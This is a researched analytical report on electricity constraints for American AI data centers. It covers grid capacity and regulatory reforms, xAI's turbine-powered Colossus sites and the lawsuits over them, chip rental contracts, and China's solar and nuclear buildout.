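Official figures for electricity growth are somewhat lower than the 3 to 4 percent that Fink and Musk agreed on at Davos. The United States generated about 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025, 2.8 percent more than in 2024, according to the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026). EIA's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.6 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027. The forecast increase for 2026 is 114 terawatt-hours, or an average of 13 GW over the year.

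Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so its growth shows how much more electricity customers used, not how much more the country could have produced. American generation was nearly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) points out that real electricity prices were also flat. They would have risen if the country had wanted more power and couldn't get it, so flat generation isn't proof that the country has lost the ability to build, though people often take it that way.

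Electricity demand is growing again, though more slowly than talk of an AI boom might suggest. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) summarises EIA's October forecast of 2.2 percent growth in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027. Consumption in the commercial sector, which includes data centers, grew 2.9 percent in 2025 and should grow 3.7 percent in 2026. Household prices are rising too, and EIA expects them to average 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 16.5 in 2024. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that wholesale prices in PJM's region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Others blame PJM's forecasts more than the data centers.

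Capacity is growing much faster than generation. Power companies added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and in February they planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). At full output, 86 GW could supply 86 of the largest data centers. But most of the planned capacity is solar panels and batteries, and batteries only store power that other plants have made. The official figures for 2025 imply that solar panels generated about 25 percent of their maximum possible output, the top of the range in Musk's rule of thumb, and that wind turbines generated about 35 percent.

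| Source | Planned for 2026 | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | About 11 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | None |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | About 4 GW |
| Natural gas | 6.3 GW | At most 6 GW |
| All sources | 86 GW | About 21 GW |

So the full plan would have added about 4 percent to average US electricity output, before subtracting the output of any plants that closed. Developers are falling short of the plan. EIA's November figures imply about 31 GW of new solar for the year, and operators had added only 8.3 GW of batteries by the end of June (EIA (2026)).

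To decide whether it can accept another data center, a grid operator needs to know how much power will be available in the hours when the grid is most likely to run short, which neither measure shows. Planners estimate this with effective load carrying capability, which credits each plant only with the demand it can reliably help to meet. A new solar farm gets little credit if shortages are most likely after sunset. A four-hour battery gets more at first, but once a grid has many of them, each additional one gets less because the remaining risk is of shortages that last longer than four hours.

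Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that, by this measure, the United States adds barely 15 GW a year, which factories, homes and data centers must share. They forecast that 21 GW of new data centers will open in 2026 alone. On-site generation and spare grid capacity make up the difference, but they expect the spare capacity to run out in 2027. PJM's auction to secure power plants for 2028–29 already fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, EconoTimes reported in December 2026.

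Musk's argument is therefore stronger if he means dependable capacity than if he means growth in generation. The 21 GW of new data centers also makes it less likely that large numbers of chips will sit idle in 2026. That figure is more than twice what Sightline's count of delayed projects implied, and close to the high estimate of the power that the year's American chips need.

### Gillett's rival diagnosis

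Gillett agrees with Musk that access to electricity is the main bottleneck. But he thinks the country has enough energy and struggles to connect data centers, and the plants that would supply them, to the grid. He notes that every American grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than it needs at peak demand. Grid operators also often have to run expensive local plants because the transmission lines from cheaper ones are full. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before.

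If Gillett is right, the solution is to manage the queue for grid connections better. He would let developers bid for places in small groups that get faster studies. Developers know things that no official scoring system could capture, such as whether the neighbours will object, and serious projects would outbid speculative ones. In 2025, PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion at the auction that secures power for future years, up from $2.2 billion. Gillett reports that they would have paid 63 percent less if just 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had been connected.

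The size of the queue is poor evidence of real supply or demand, though. In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of connection requests from large users, about five times its record demand (ERCOT, 2026). Developers will never build most of those projects. Many power plants in the queue could also drop out, even if they were studied tomorrow.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that about 57 GW of projects in PJM have finished their studies and received or signed agreements, yet many still don't get built. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas, mostly because of permit refusals, supply delays or financing that fell through. A faster queue would have done little to get those projects built. Gillett also reports that ERCOT expects to have too little power in the summer of 2028, which suggests that delivery is not the only problem.

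The two diagnoses are compatible. American power plants could generate far more energy over a year than customers use, but the grid lacks enough dependable supply and room on the lines during the small number of hours when demand peaks.

### Room outside the peak hours

Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and their connection studies assume the same worst-case conditions, as CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes. Much of the equipment is lightly used for the rest of the year. In Texas, 42 percent of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. The energy secretary's advisers describe a utility that could serve a particular data center for about 350 days a year, but the site could still wait years for a connection because of the other 15 days.

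A data center that agrees to cut its use on such days could in principle connect much sooner. A study cited by both Works in Progress and Epoch AI found that the existing grid, across most of the country, could take on about 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent. That is more than twice the shortfall Morgan Stanley expects by 2028. A cut of 1 percent would make room for 126 GW.

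Gillett describes the arrangement as disconnecting for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time, but Epoch AI explains that most of the reductions would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. On average, a site would give up about a quarter of its power during those hours and run normally for the rest of the year.

How hard that is depends on the kind of work. A company that trains its own models can pause a training run and resume it later, since large runs already have to survive frequent chip failures. Knowledge Problem's *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid* points out that a cloud provider such as Amazon has less freedom, because the work belongs to its customers. The provider could instead keep the chips running on batteries. Gillett cites a cost of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, or $1.3 billion for a 1 GW site. The GB300 chips for the same site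 cost $12.5 billion to $16 billion, so batteries would add 8 to 10 percent to that cost.

This arrangement is still mostly untried. Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, but no one has coordinated anything close to 76 GW, and Epoch AI warns that the study may be too optimistic. When PJM proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centers volunteered, the industry objected that existing customers would not have to do the same. A flexible site also still needs a substation and its transformers, which may be years away. The grid's spare capacity also shrinks with each new data center that runs around the clock.

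The study is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast that spare capacity will run out in 2027. The forecast assumes new data centers will want full power when demand peaks, whereas the 76 GW is available only if they accept less at those times.

### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Epoch AI makes the best economic case against Musk's claim. It estimates that chips cost about ten times as much as power in the leading data centers. If a company spends $10 on chips for every dollar it spends on electricity, tripling the price of electricity raises its total from $11 to $13, an increase of 18 percent. That increase would be unwelcome but would hardly justify leaving the chips unused. AI companies can therefore afford power that a steel mill or an ordinary utility would reject as too expensive.

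Delay costs them far more. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic's sales imply tens of billions of dollars of yearly revenue per gigawatt. A company in that position should be willing to overpay for generators that arrive two years early. Epoch's example is small gas turbines derived from jet engines, which can be ready in 18 to 24 months. An efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses waste heat from its gas turbine to make more electricity, takes 36 to 48 months, but the small turbines cost over 50 percent more in some cases.

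Epoch assumes that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030, a deliberately high figure, and adds up the sources that could supply it. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then. Solar farms could supply the equivalent of another 40 GW over five years, and flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts more. Epoch concludes that power problems will probably delay data centers by months, not years.

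The gas figure should be much lower for the United States, as Epoch partly acknowledges. Turbine makers sell worldwide and get only 20 to 40 percent of their revenue from American customers. If that share holds, the United States would get 40 to 80 GW of the 200 GW. Planners count on about 80 percent of gas capacity at peak times, which leaves 32 to 64 GW, and utilities want much of that for other customers. AI companies could outbid the utilities, but in the short run this would only shift the shortage to those customers, because building more turbine factories takes years.

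Musk worried most about turbines, saying makers had sold out through 2030. Delivery times for large turbines have stretched to three or four years, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants on the grid in each of 2026 and 2027. But data center owners found other suppliers, including makers of fuel cells and large piston engines, and their spending seems to have eased the problem considerably. The analysts now say the turbine shortage proved far easier to get around than many had feared.

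Companies are therefore moving rapidly to on-site generation. Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 GW of it in 2026, and Google is installing 930 MW of turbines at one off-grid campus, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to the PJM grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Many AI companies have also accepted less reliable power so that they don't have to buy a full set of spare generators.

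Permits and public consent are harder to secure with money. In PJM, permitting accounted for 29 percent of changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, more than the 23 percent due to supply delays. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that data centers have drawn criticism from both parties, in part over electricity bills. Several local governments in Texas have tried to restrict them through zoning or temporary bans, according to Techstrong IT. New power lines also meet resistance, and they need a regulator's approval even when a company offers to pay for them. In the summer of 2026, two leading Texas Republicans asked the state's utility regulator to reject $33 billion worth of high-voltage lines that could help supply data centers, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid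 plans*.

Epoch makes a good argument against the claim that AI will run out of electricity altogether, but it applies less to the next year or two. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote for Epoch that American supply will "probably" keep up with data centers.

### New rules for large users

Regulators spent 2026 trying to make connections faster and to stop other customers from paying for them. On 18 June FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees. It told each one to justify its rules for large users or explain how it would change them. In PJM's case, FERC found that the rules appeared unjust or unreasonable because they lacked, among other things:

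- a clear application and study process for large loads, which it proposed to define as new sites of 50 MW or more;
- a standard agreement to recover the cost of upgrades, so that it doesn't fall on other customers;
- a form of grid service for sites willing to limit their use at certain times.

The third item would give flexible data centers the bargain described above. PJM had 60 days to answer, but only 30 to report on how it would secure enough generation for new and existing large loads. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders don't change any grid operator's rules on their own. FERC also asked that any changes cause little disruption to agreements already under way. The orders could do little for a site that needed power in 2026.

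In January, FERC accepted the Southwest Power Pool's rules for connecting very large users and the new power plants meant to serve them, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). PJM has separately proposed services, ranging from guaranteed to interruptible power, for data centers built beside power plants. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that none of these services was fully settled in June.

Texas had already passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, that requires sites of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their plans and accept cuts in their power supply, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). On 18 June 2026, the day FERC issued its orders, the state's utility regulator approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all eligible large projects together and then publishes a plan for the lines they need. ERCOT (2026) called it the first such process for large users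 at any American grid operator.

ERCOT was due to tell developers on 7 August how it had classified their projects. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data center connections until the state had answers about their use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT suspended the notices and began to audit about 300 proposed data centers. It plans to finish by 10 December 2026, and Batch Zero cannot continue until the audit is done, according to Utility Dive.

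## Colossus: how Musk's own AI company powered its chips

xAI was the first large AI developer to build around the wait for a grid connection. Utilities had indicated that it would take years to power the first group of chips at Colossus, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by an energy data firm. In June 2024 xAI brought gas generators on trailers to a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and the first chips were running by September. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* says the company installed 100,000 of them in 122 days.

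Michigan Public (2024) reported that more than a dozen generators were burning gas at Colossus that September, near historically Black neighbourhoods with high asthma rates and low life expectancy.

xAI then doubled the site. Musk planned to add 50,000 H100 chips and 50,000 of the similar H200, according to Wang (2024), in *Inside the xAI AI Data Center*, and Epoch AI has the site reaching twice its original computing power in February 2025. The grid caught up later. On top of the 150 MW that the site was drawing by May 2025, xAI asked for another 150, which Cleanview believes it now has, judging by satellite images of a second substation. xAI had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. Twelve remain, with a combined capacity of 198 MW, so the site has about 500 MW in all. A 100 MW solar farm is under construction there too. By Musk's own rule of thumb, it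 would average 20 to 25 MW.

### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

At Colossus 2, xAI ran chips for about 13 months without grid power. The data center is in Memphis, but most of its power comes from Southaven, just over the border in Mississippi. In mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant there, and Mississippi soon let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter*. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

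Epoch tracks the site through satellite images and matches them to chip counts in the prospectus of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. It measures the site's size by IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

| Date | Chips installed | IT power | Gas turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 27 by the end of the year (495 MW) |
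| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 46 by spring (about 1 GW) |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 59 in mid-May (1.3 GW), 69 in July (1.8 GW) |
| February 2027 (projected) | About 710,000 | 1,531 MW | Not known |

The last chip count assumes the same power per chip as in June 2026. The July turbine figures come from Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and the earlier ones come from Cleanview.

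Workers began clearing land beside the existing warehouse in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running within eight months, and the site reached 946 MW in less than sixteen. By comparison, just the studies for a grid connection take a median of 34 months.

Once the turbines were in place, electricity may no longer have been the tightest limit. Epoch calculated that in June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the generators about 900 MW. For early 2027, it expects enough power for 1,500 MW and enough cooling for about 1,390 MW, with mobile coolers making up the difference. These gaps are smaller than the likely error in the estimates, but they suggest that xAI was finding generators at least as fast as it could install cooling.

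### What the batteries do

Training an AI model makes a site's power demand swing within seconds. Thousands of chips each calculate adjustments to the same model from their own share of the data, then exchange results before any of them can start the next round. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while waiting. Because they all wait at about the same time, the whole building's demand drops and then jumps back. Meta's engineers, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale*, described instant swings of tens of megawatts when training their Llama models.

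Generators cannot easily follow such swings. When demand jumps, a turbine's heavy rotor slows until more fuel reaches it, and the frequency of the current falls. When demand drops, the rotor speeds up. If the frequency strays too far, protective equipment shuts the generator down or disconnects the load. On a public grid, the disturbance is spread across hundreds of generators, but the Southaven turbines had to absorb it on their own.

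One remedy is to have waiting chips do useless calculations. Engineers built a setting for this called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". At a gigawatt site, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, according to SemiAnalysis.

xAI chose Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Tesla. They respond within milliseconds, discharging when demand jumps and charging when it falls, so the turbines can run at a nearly constant output. Suppose demand alternates every second between 800 and 1,000 MW. The turbines can run steadily at 900 MW while the batteries supply or absorb the other 100. Each one-second swing moves only 28 kilowatt-hours, about half of what an electric car's battery holds. Smoothing therefore takes batteries with a high power rating but very little stored energy.

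xAI has bought much more storage than smoothing requires. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks at its Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. In November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that Colossus 2 was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours, possibly the largest battery installation in the world. That could run the entire site for more than three hours. It could cover for failed turbines, or let the site stop drawing from the grid when demand elsewhere peaks, which might make a utility more willing to connect it.

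Musk wrote on 29 November that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, was connecting Colossus 2 at 500 kilovolts, which would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA has given no figure and that its last documented approval was for somewhat more than 100 MW. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the day after Musk's post that Colossus 2 and TVA were officially linked, and that TVA did not expect this to affect electricity rates in Memphis.

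### Is there enough power for 1.2 million chips?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center, at 946 MW. On 6 November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 second, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. A newer Epoch AI estimate, probably from the 23 November update of *AI data centers*, ranks Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

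Musk expects the site to grow much faster than Epoch does. He wrote that it would hold "around 1.2M Blackwells" by the end of 2026, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the binding constraint was power, which few people really had.

Two methods suggest that those 1.2 million chips would need about 3.6 GW. Musk estimated in February that each gigawatt of generation could power 330,000 chips, which gives 3.6 GW. Epoch's figures for June work out at 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or 2.6 GW in total. Epoch multiplies IT power by up to 1.4 to include cooling and other losses, which raises the total to as much as 3.6 GW.

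| Power supply | Capacity | Chips it could run, by Musk's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven turbines, July 2026 | 1.8 GW | 590,000 |
| Turbines plus TVA's documented approval | 1.9 GW | 620,000 |
| Turbines plus the TVA link as Musk describes it | 2.8 GW | 920,000 |
| Needed for 1.2 million chips | 3.6 GW | 1,200,000 |

Even if Musk is right about the TVA link, the site would lack power for about 280,000 chips. The batteries can't fill the gap, because they only store electricity. Turbines that arrived after July would narrow it, but to add even 0.6 GW, xAI would need more than twenty extra turbines of the average size already there.

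Musk may have been counting each Blackwell chip as two, since it contains two large pieces of silicon that Nvidia has sometimes counted as separate processors. By that count, 1.2 million Blackwells would be 600,000 whole chips and would need about 1.8 GW, roughly what the turbines could supply in July. This would also fit Epoch's latest estimate, since 1,246 MW is enough for about 580,000 chips. If he did mean 1.2 million whole chips, many of them will probably be idle at the end of the year for lack of power, as he predicted at Davos.

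### The permits and the neighbours

xAI saved time in Southaven by installing turbines before it had an air permit for them. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company it didn't need one. The regulator regarded the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law treats them as stationary, because they can't move under their own power.

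The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary on 14 April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). They allege that xAI needed permits and the best available pollution controls before it ran the turbines. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint covers at least 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The increase is plausible, since the 1,775 MW there in July would emit about 6,100 tons if emissions grew in proportion to the plant's capacity. Both figures are the plaintiffs' allegations, not measurements of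 the air that residents breathe.

Outsiders also had trouble finding out how many turbines there were. The groups behind the lawsuit believed there were 33 when they filed it, and the regulator then confirmed 46. Gaffney writes that by July the regulator had counted 69, more than twice as many as the company had previously acknowledged.

In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW. The permit doesn't cover the trailer-mounted turbines. xAI had installed none of the permanent generators by mid-May, and the Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed the permit.

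In May the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut down the turbines. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The US Justice Department then intervened on the company's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok, xAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had already found the turbines in violation of federal law, which is hard to reconcile with the government's position.

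On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, calls such lawsuits an essential backstop when regulators fail to act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). On 30 October, Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan.

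The October ruling removes xAI's main argument for running the turbines without permits, but it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, running 27 turbines for a year would cost at most about $1.2 billion. SpaceX could afford that, but an order to switch off the turbines would do far more damage. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

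In a separate proposed class action over noise, residents say the plant reduces the value of their homes and their quality of life (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX answered that several of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). Gaffney describes a constant drone inside nearby houses despite a $7 million sound wall. One mother of young children told her the noise keeps them awake and the family couldn't afford to move. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

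So a company with enough money can generate its own power within months instead of waiting for the grid, at least where a state regulator is willing to help. Much of the harm falls on people who live near the generators, and the company still faces legal risk long after the chips are running.

### Renting out the chips

Starting an AI data center sooner is worth a lot of money. Gaffney reports Cleanview's estimate that these data centers earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, 946 MW would bring in $790 million to $950 million a month. SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, so the turbines would pay for themselves if they started the site three or four months earlier.

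SpaceX's actual rental contracts are larger still. In May 2026 Anthropic, which competes with xAI, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use computing at Colossus and Colossus 2, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, and the two contracts total about $75 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The start-up Reflection AI also rents chips at Colossus 2, and the coding company Cursor trained a model there in exchange for data and intellectual property, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. SpaceX has since agreed to buy Cursor.

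The rentals have already raised SpaceX's revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's full fee for three months would be $3.75 billion, about half of that.

Google's contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, at roughly $8,400 a month each. Epoch's estimate of what Colossus 2 cost to build comes to about $81,000 per chip. If Google's chips cost about the same to install, the rent would cover that cost in about ten months, not counting fuel and staff. Google designs its own AI chips and has built data centers for decades. It would hardly pay so much if it could soon run as many chips in its own building.

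Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* goes further and says SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. It relies on a draft of the prospectus, which gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips themselves, since Epoch estimates about $38 million per megawatt for the whole site.

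The contracts are good evidence that chips with power to run are scarce but, like other computing prices, weaker evidence that electricity is the cause. SpaceX might also have rented out less computing capacity if more people had wanted to use Grok. The income isn't guaranteed, since either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX is nevertheless building as if demand will last. It now plans to add about 13 GW of data centers in 2027, up from 10 GW, and Knuhtsen and colleagues count 3.6 GW already under construction. They identified more than 9 GW of data centers in total but only a little over 8 GW of power for them. They write that SpaceX often finds a site's power supply after construction begins.

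## China's solar buildout

Musk exempted China from his forecast because it is adding so much electricity. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he believed that China could make 1,500 GW of solar panels a year and was installing over 1,000 GW. Either he or Fink added that it was building 100 GW of nuclear plants. The manufacturing figure is somewhat too high, the installation figure is more than three times the official one, and the nuclear figure is about double the real one. Even on the corrected figures, China adds far more electricity than the United States.

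### Factories, panels and solar farms

To make a solar panel, one factory purifies silicon into polysilicon, another melts it and cuts it into thin wafers, a third turns the wafers into cells that generate current, and a fourth wires the cells into modules, as the industry calls finished panels. Each stage has its own capacity, the amount its factories could make in a year at full speed.

China's wafer capacity in 2024 was 1,349 GW, out of 1,395 GW worldwide, according to pv magazine USA's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). The China Photovoltaic Industry Association counted 1,430 GW of module capacity worldwide in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. People's Daily's *China's solar capacity surpasses coal, reshaping the nation's energy mix* (2026) puts China's share of module capacity at more than 80 percent, or at least 1,140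 GW. Musk's figure of 1,500 GW therefore exceeds the world's module capacity but is only 11 percent above China's wafer capacity.

Chinese solar panel factories left roughly half their capacity idle in 2025, based on either of two production figures. CPIA counted 574.5 GW of modules, while GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025* cites an estimate of about 620 GW from the trade group SolarPower Europe.

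China added a record 315 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to National Energy Administration (NEA) figures reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The world added just over 600 GW that year by the International Energy Agency's count, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*, so China can't have installed 1,000 GW. Musk may have confused a year's installations with China's total solar capacity, which was 1,200 GW at the end of 2025.

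*A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), published by IEA-PVPS, a solar research programme of the International Energy Agency, gives a higher estimate of 415 GW for 2025. NEA counts the power that can be delivered by inverters, which turn the direct current from panels into the alternating current the grid uses, while the higher figure probably adds up the capacity of the panels. This would explain the gap, because developers usually install more panels than the inverters can handle at noon to get more power in the morning and evening. Panel capacity is the better measure for comparing installations with factory output.

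| China in 2025 | Panels |
|---|---|
| Module factory capacity | At least 1,140 GW a year |
| Modules made | 575 to 620 GW |
| Modules installed in China | About 415 GW |
| Left over for export and stocks | 160 to 205 GW |

Exports have since become more important. China exported 22 GW of modules in September 2026, mainly to the Middle East, according to *China's Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026* (Bhambhani, 2026). That was more than it installed at home in an average month that year.

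The nuclear figure depends on whether approved reactors count as being built. At the end of 2025, China had 53 reactors (63 GW) under construction or approved, according to Science and Technology Daily's *中国核电工程建设规模稳居世界第一* (2026). Only 36 were under construction in June, according to ANI's *China's Nuclear Capacity Rises 87% in a Decade* (2026), or about 43 GW at the same average size. The government approved eight more on 31 July (World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026)), which adds 9 or 10 GW to the approved total. The 100 GW in the interview may be a garbled version of the government's target of 110 GW in operation by 2030, according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026), up from about 62 GW at the end of 2025.

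### Redoing Musk's calculation

Dividing China's real installations by four or five gives much less than the 250 GW of steady-state power that Musk calculated.

| Solar installed in a year | Divided by five | Divided by four | Share of average US use (500 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's figure, 1,000 GW | 200 GW | 250 GW | 40–50% |
| IEA-PVPS estimate for 2025, 415 GW | 83 GW | 104 GW | 17–21% |
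| Official figure for 2025, 315 GW | 63 GW | 79 GW | 13–16% |

Even the last row is too generous, because Chinese panels produce less than Musk's rule of thumb implies. Wind and solar together supplied 22 percent of China's electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Nuclear power supplied 485 terawatt-hours, or 4.6 percent of the total, according to Science and Technology Daily, which implies a total of about 10,500 terawatt-hours. Wind and solar therefore produced about 2,300 terawatt-hours, an average of 265 GW. Their combined capacity grew from about 1,400 to 1,840 GW during the year, so they ran at roughly 16 percent of capacity.

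Wind turbines usually have a higher capacity factor than solar panels, so the figure for solar alone must be below 16 percent. In the United States, solar's capacity factor is about 25 percent. China's is lower partly because many of its panels are on rooftops in the cloudier east, and partly because the grid can't take all the power they produce. At 16 percent, the 315 GW installed in 2025 would produce an average of 50 GW, which is one-tenth of American consumption, not the half that Musk claimed.

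The solar panels China added in one record year should still produce an average of 50 GW, more than three times the roughly 14 GW by which average American generation grew in 2025. The reactors that China had approved or was building at the end of 2025 will eventually average about 56 GW, since its nuclear plants run at 89 percent of capacity. One year of solar therefore added nearly as much electricity as a nuclear program that will take most of a decade, which supports Musk's remark that solar is "the biggest thing in China".

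Solar panels that average 50 GW would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply that power around the clock, if the panels carry the load for ten hours a day. That is almost 120 times what xAI is installing at Colossus 2. China still relies on coal plants for much of the balancing that solar power needs.

### How China built so fast

China's solar industry nearly collapsed before it came to dominate the world market. In 2010 Chinese companies made 8 GW of solar cells, about half the global total, but they imported over 90 percent of their polysilicon and sold over 70 percent of their products to Europe and the United States. Several Western countries began trade cases against them in 2011. Foreign sales fell sharply, and even leading firms lost large amounts of money.

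Beijing responded by creating customers at home. From 2012, central and local governments introduced tax breaks, subsidies and manufacturing standards, and generators received a fixed price for their solar power, so developers could calculate their income years ahead and borrow against it. In 2015 a "top runner" program began to reward more advanced panels. From 2021, developers built huge solar and wind bases in the deserts. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presents these policies as wise planning. They gave manufacturers a market big enough to justify enormous factories, but manufacturers also lost money, which the newspaper says less about.

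In 2024, the world's factories could make more than twice as many solar panels as customers installed, and this excess capacity kept prices low (TaiyangNews' *IEA*). Once a factory exists, its owner loses less by selling panels at a loss than by closing, so long as the price covers materials and wages. Competitors do the same, so the price falls towards the cost of running the cheapest plants. The manufacturers' shareholders and lenders are in effect subsidising solar developers in China and abroad.

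The huge factory capacity that impressed Musk is partly a sign of an industry in trouble. The price war had begun to reduce output by 2025. China's polysilicon production fell 26 percent that year, its first annual decline since 2013, and wafer production fell almost 10 percent, its first since 2009, according to PVTIME's *PVBL Report*. In February 2026 Wang Bohua, an adviser to CPIA, called for an end to "malign" price competition, pv magazine reported. The government ended tax rebates on solar exports on 1 April.

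Cheap panels would have been much less useful without lines to carry the power. China's best sites for large solar farms are in the deserts of the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east, often more than a thousand miles away. China connects them with ultra-high-voltage lines to reduce losses. The power a line loses as heat is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the voltage, which halves the current needed to deliver the same power, cuts the loss by three-quarters.

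Two state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid. They can plan a line across several provinces, spread its cost over hundreds of millions of customers and start work once the central government approves. American developers need the consent of regulators in each state along the route, and often of landowners who gain nothing from the line. The columnist Ravi Kant writes in Asia Times that the United States built 888 miles of transmission lines in 2024, when it needed about 5,000 a year. China builds faster partly because people who live along the route have less chance to object.

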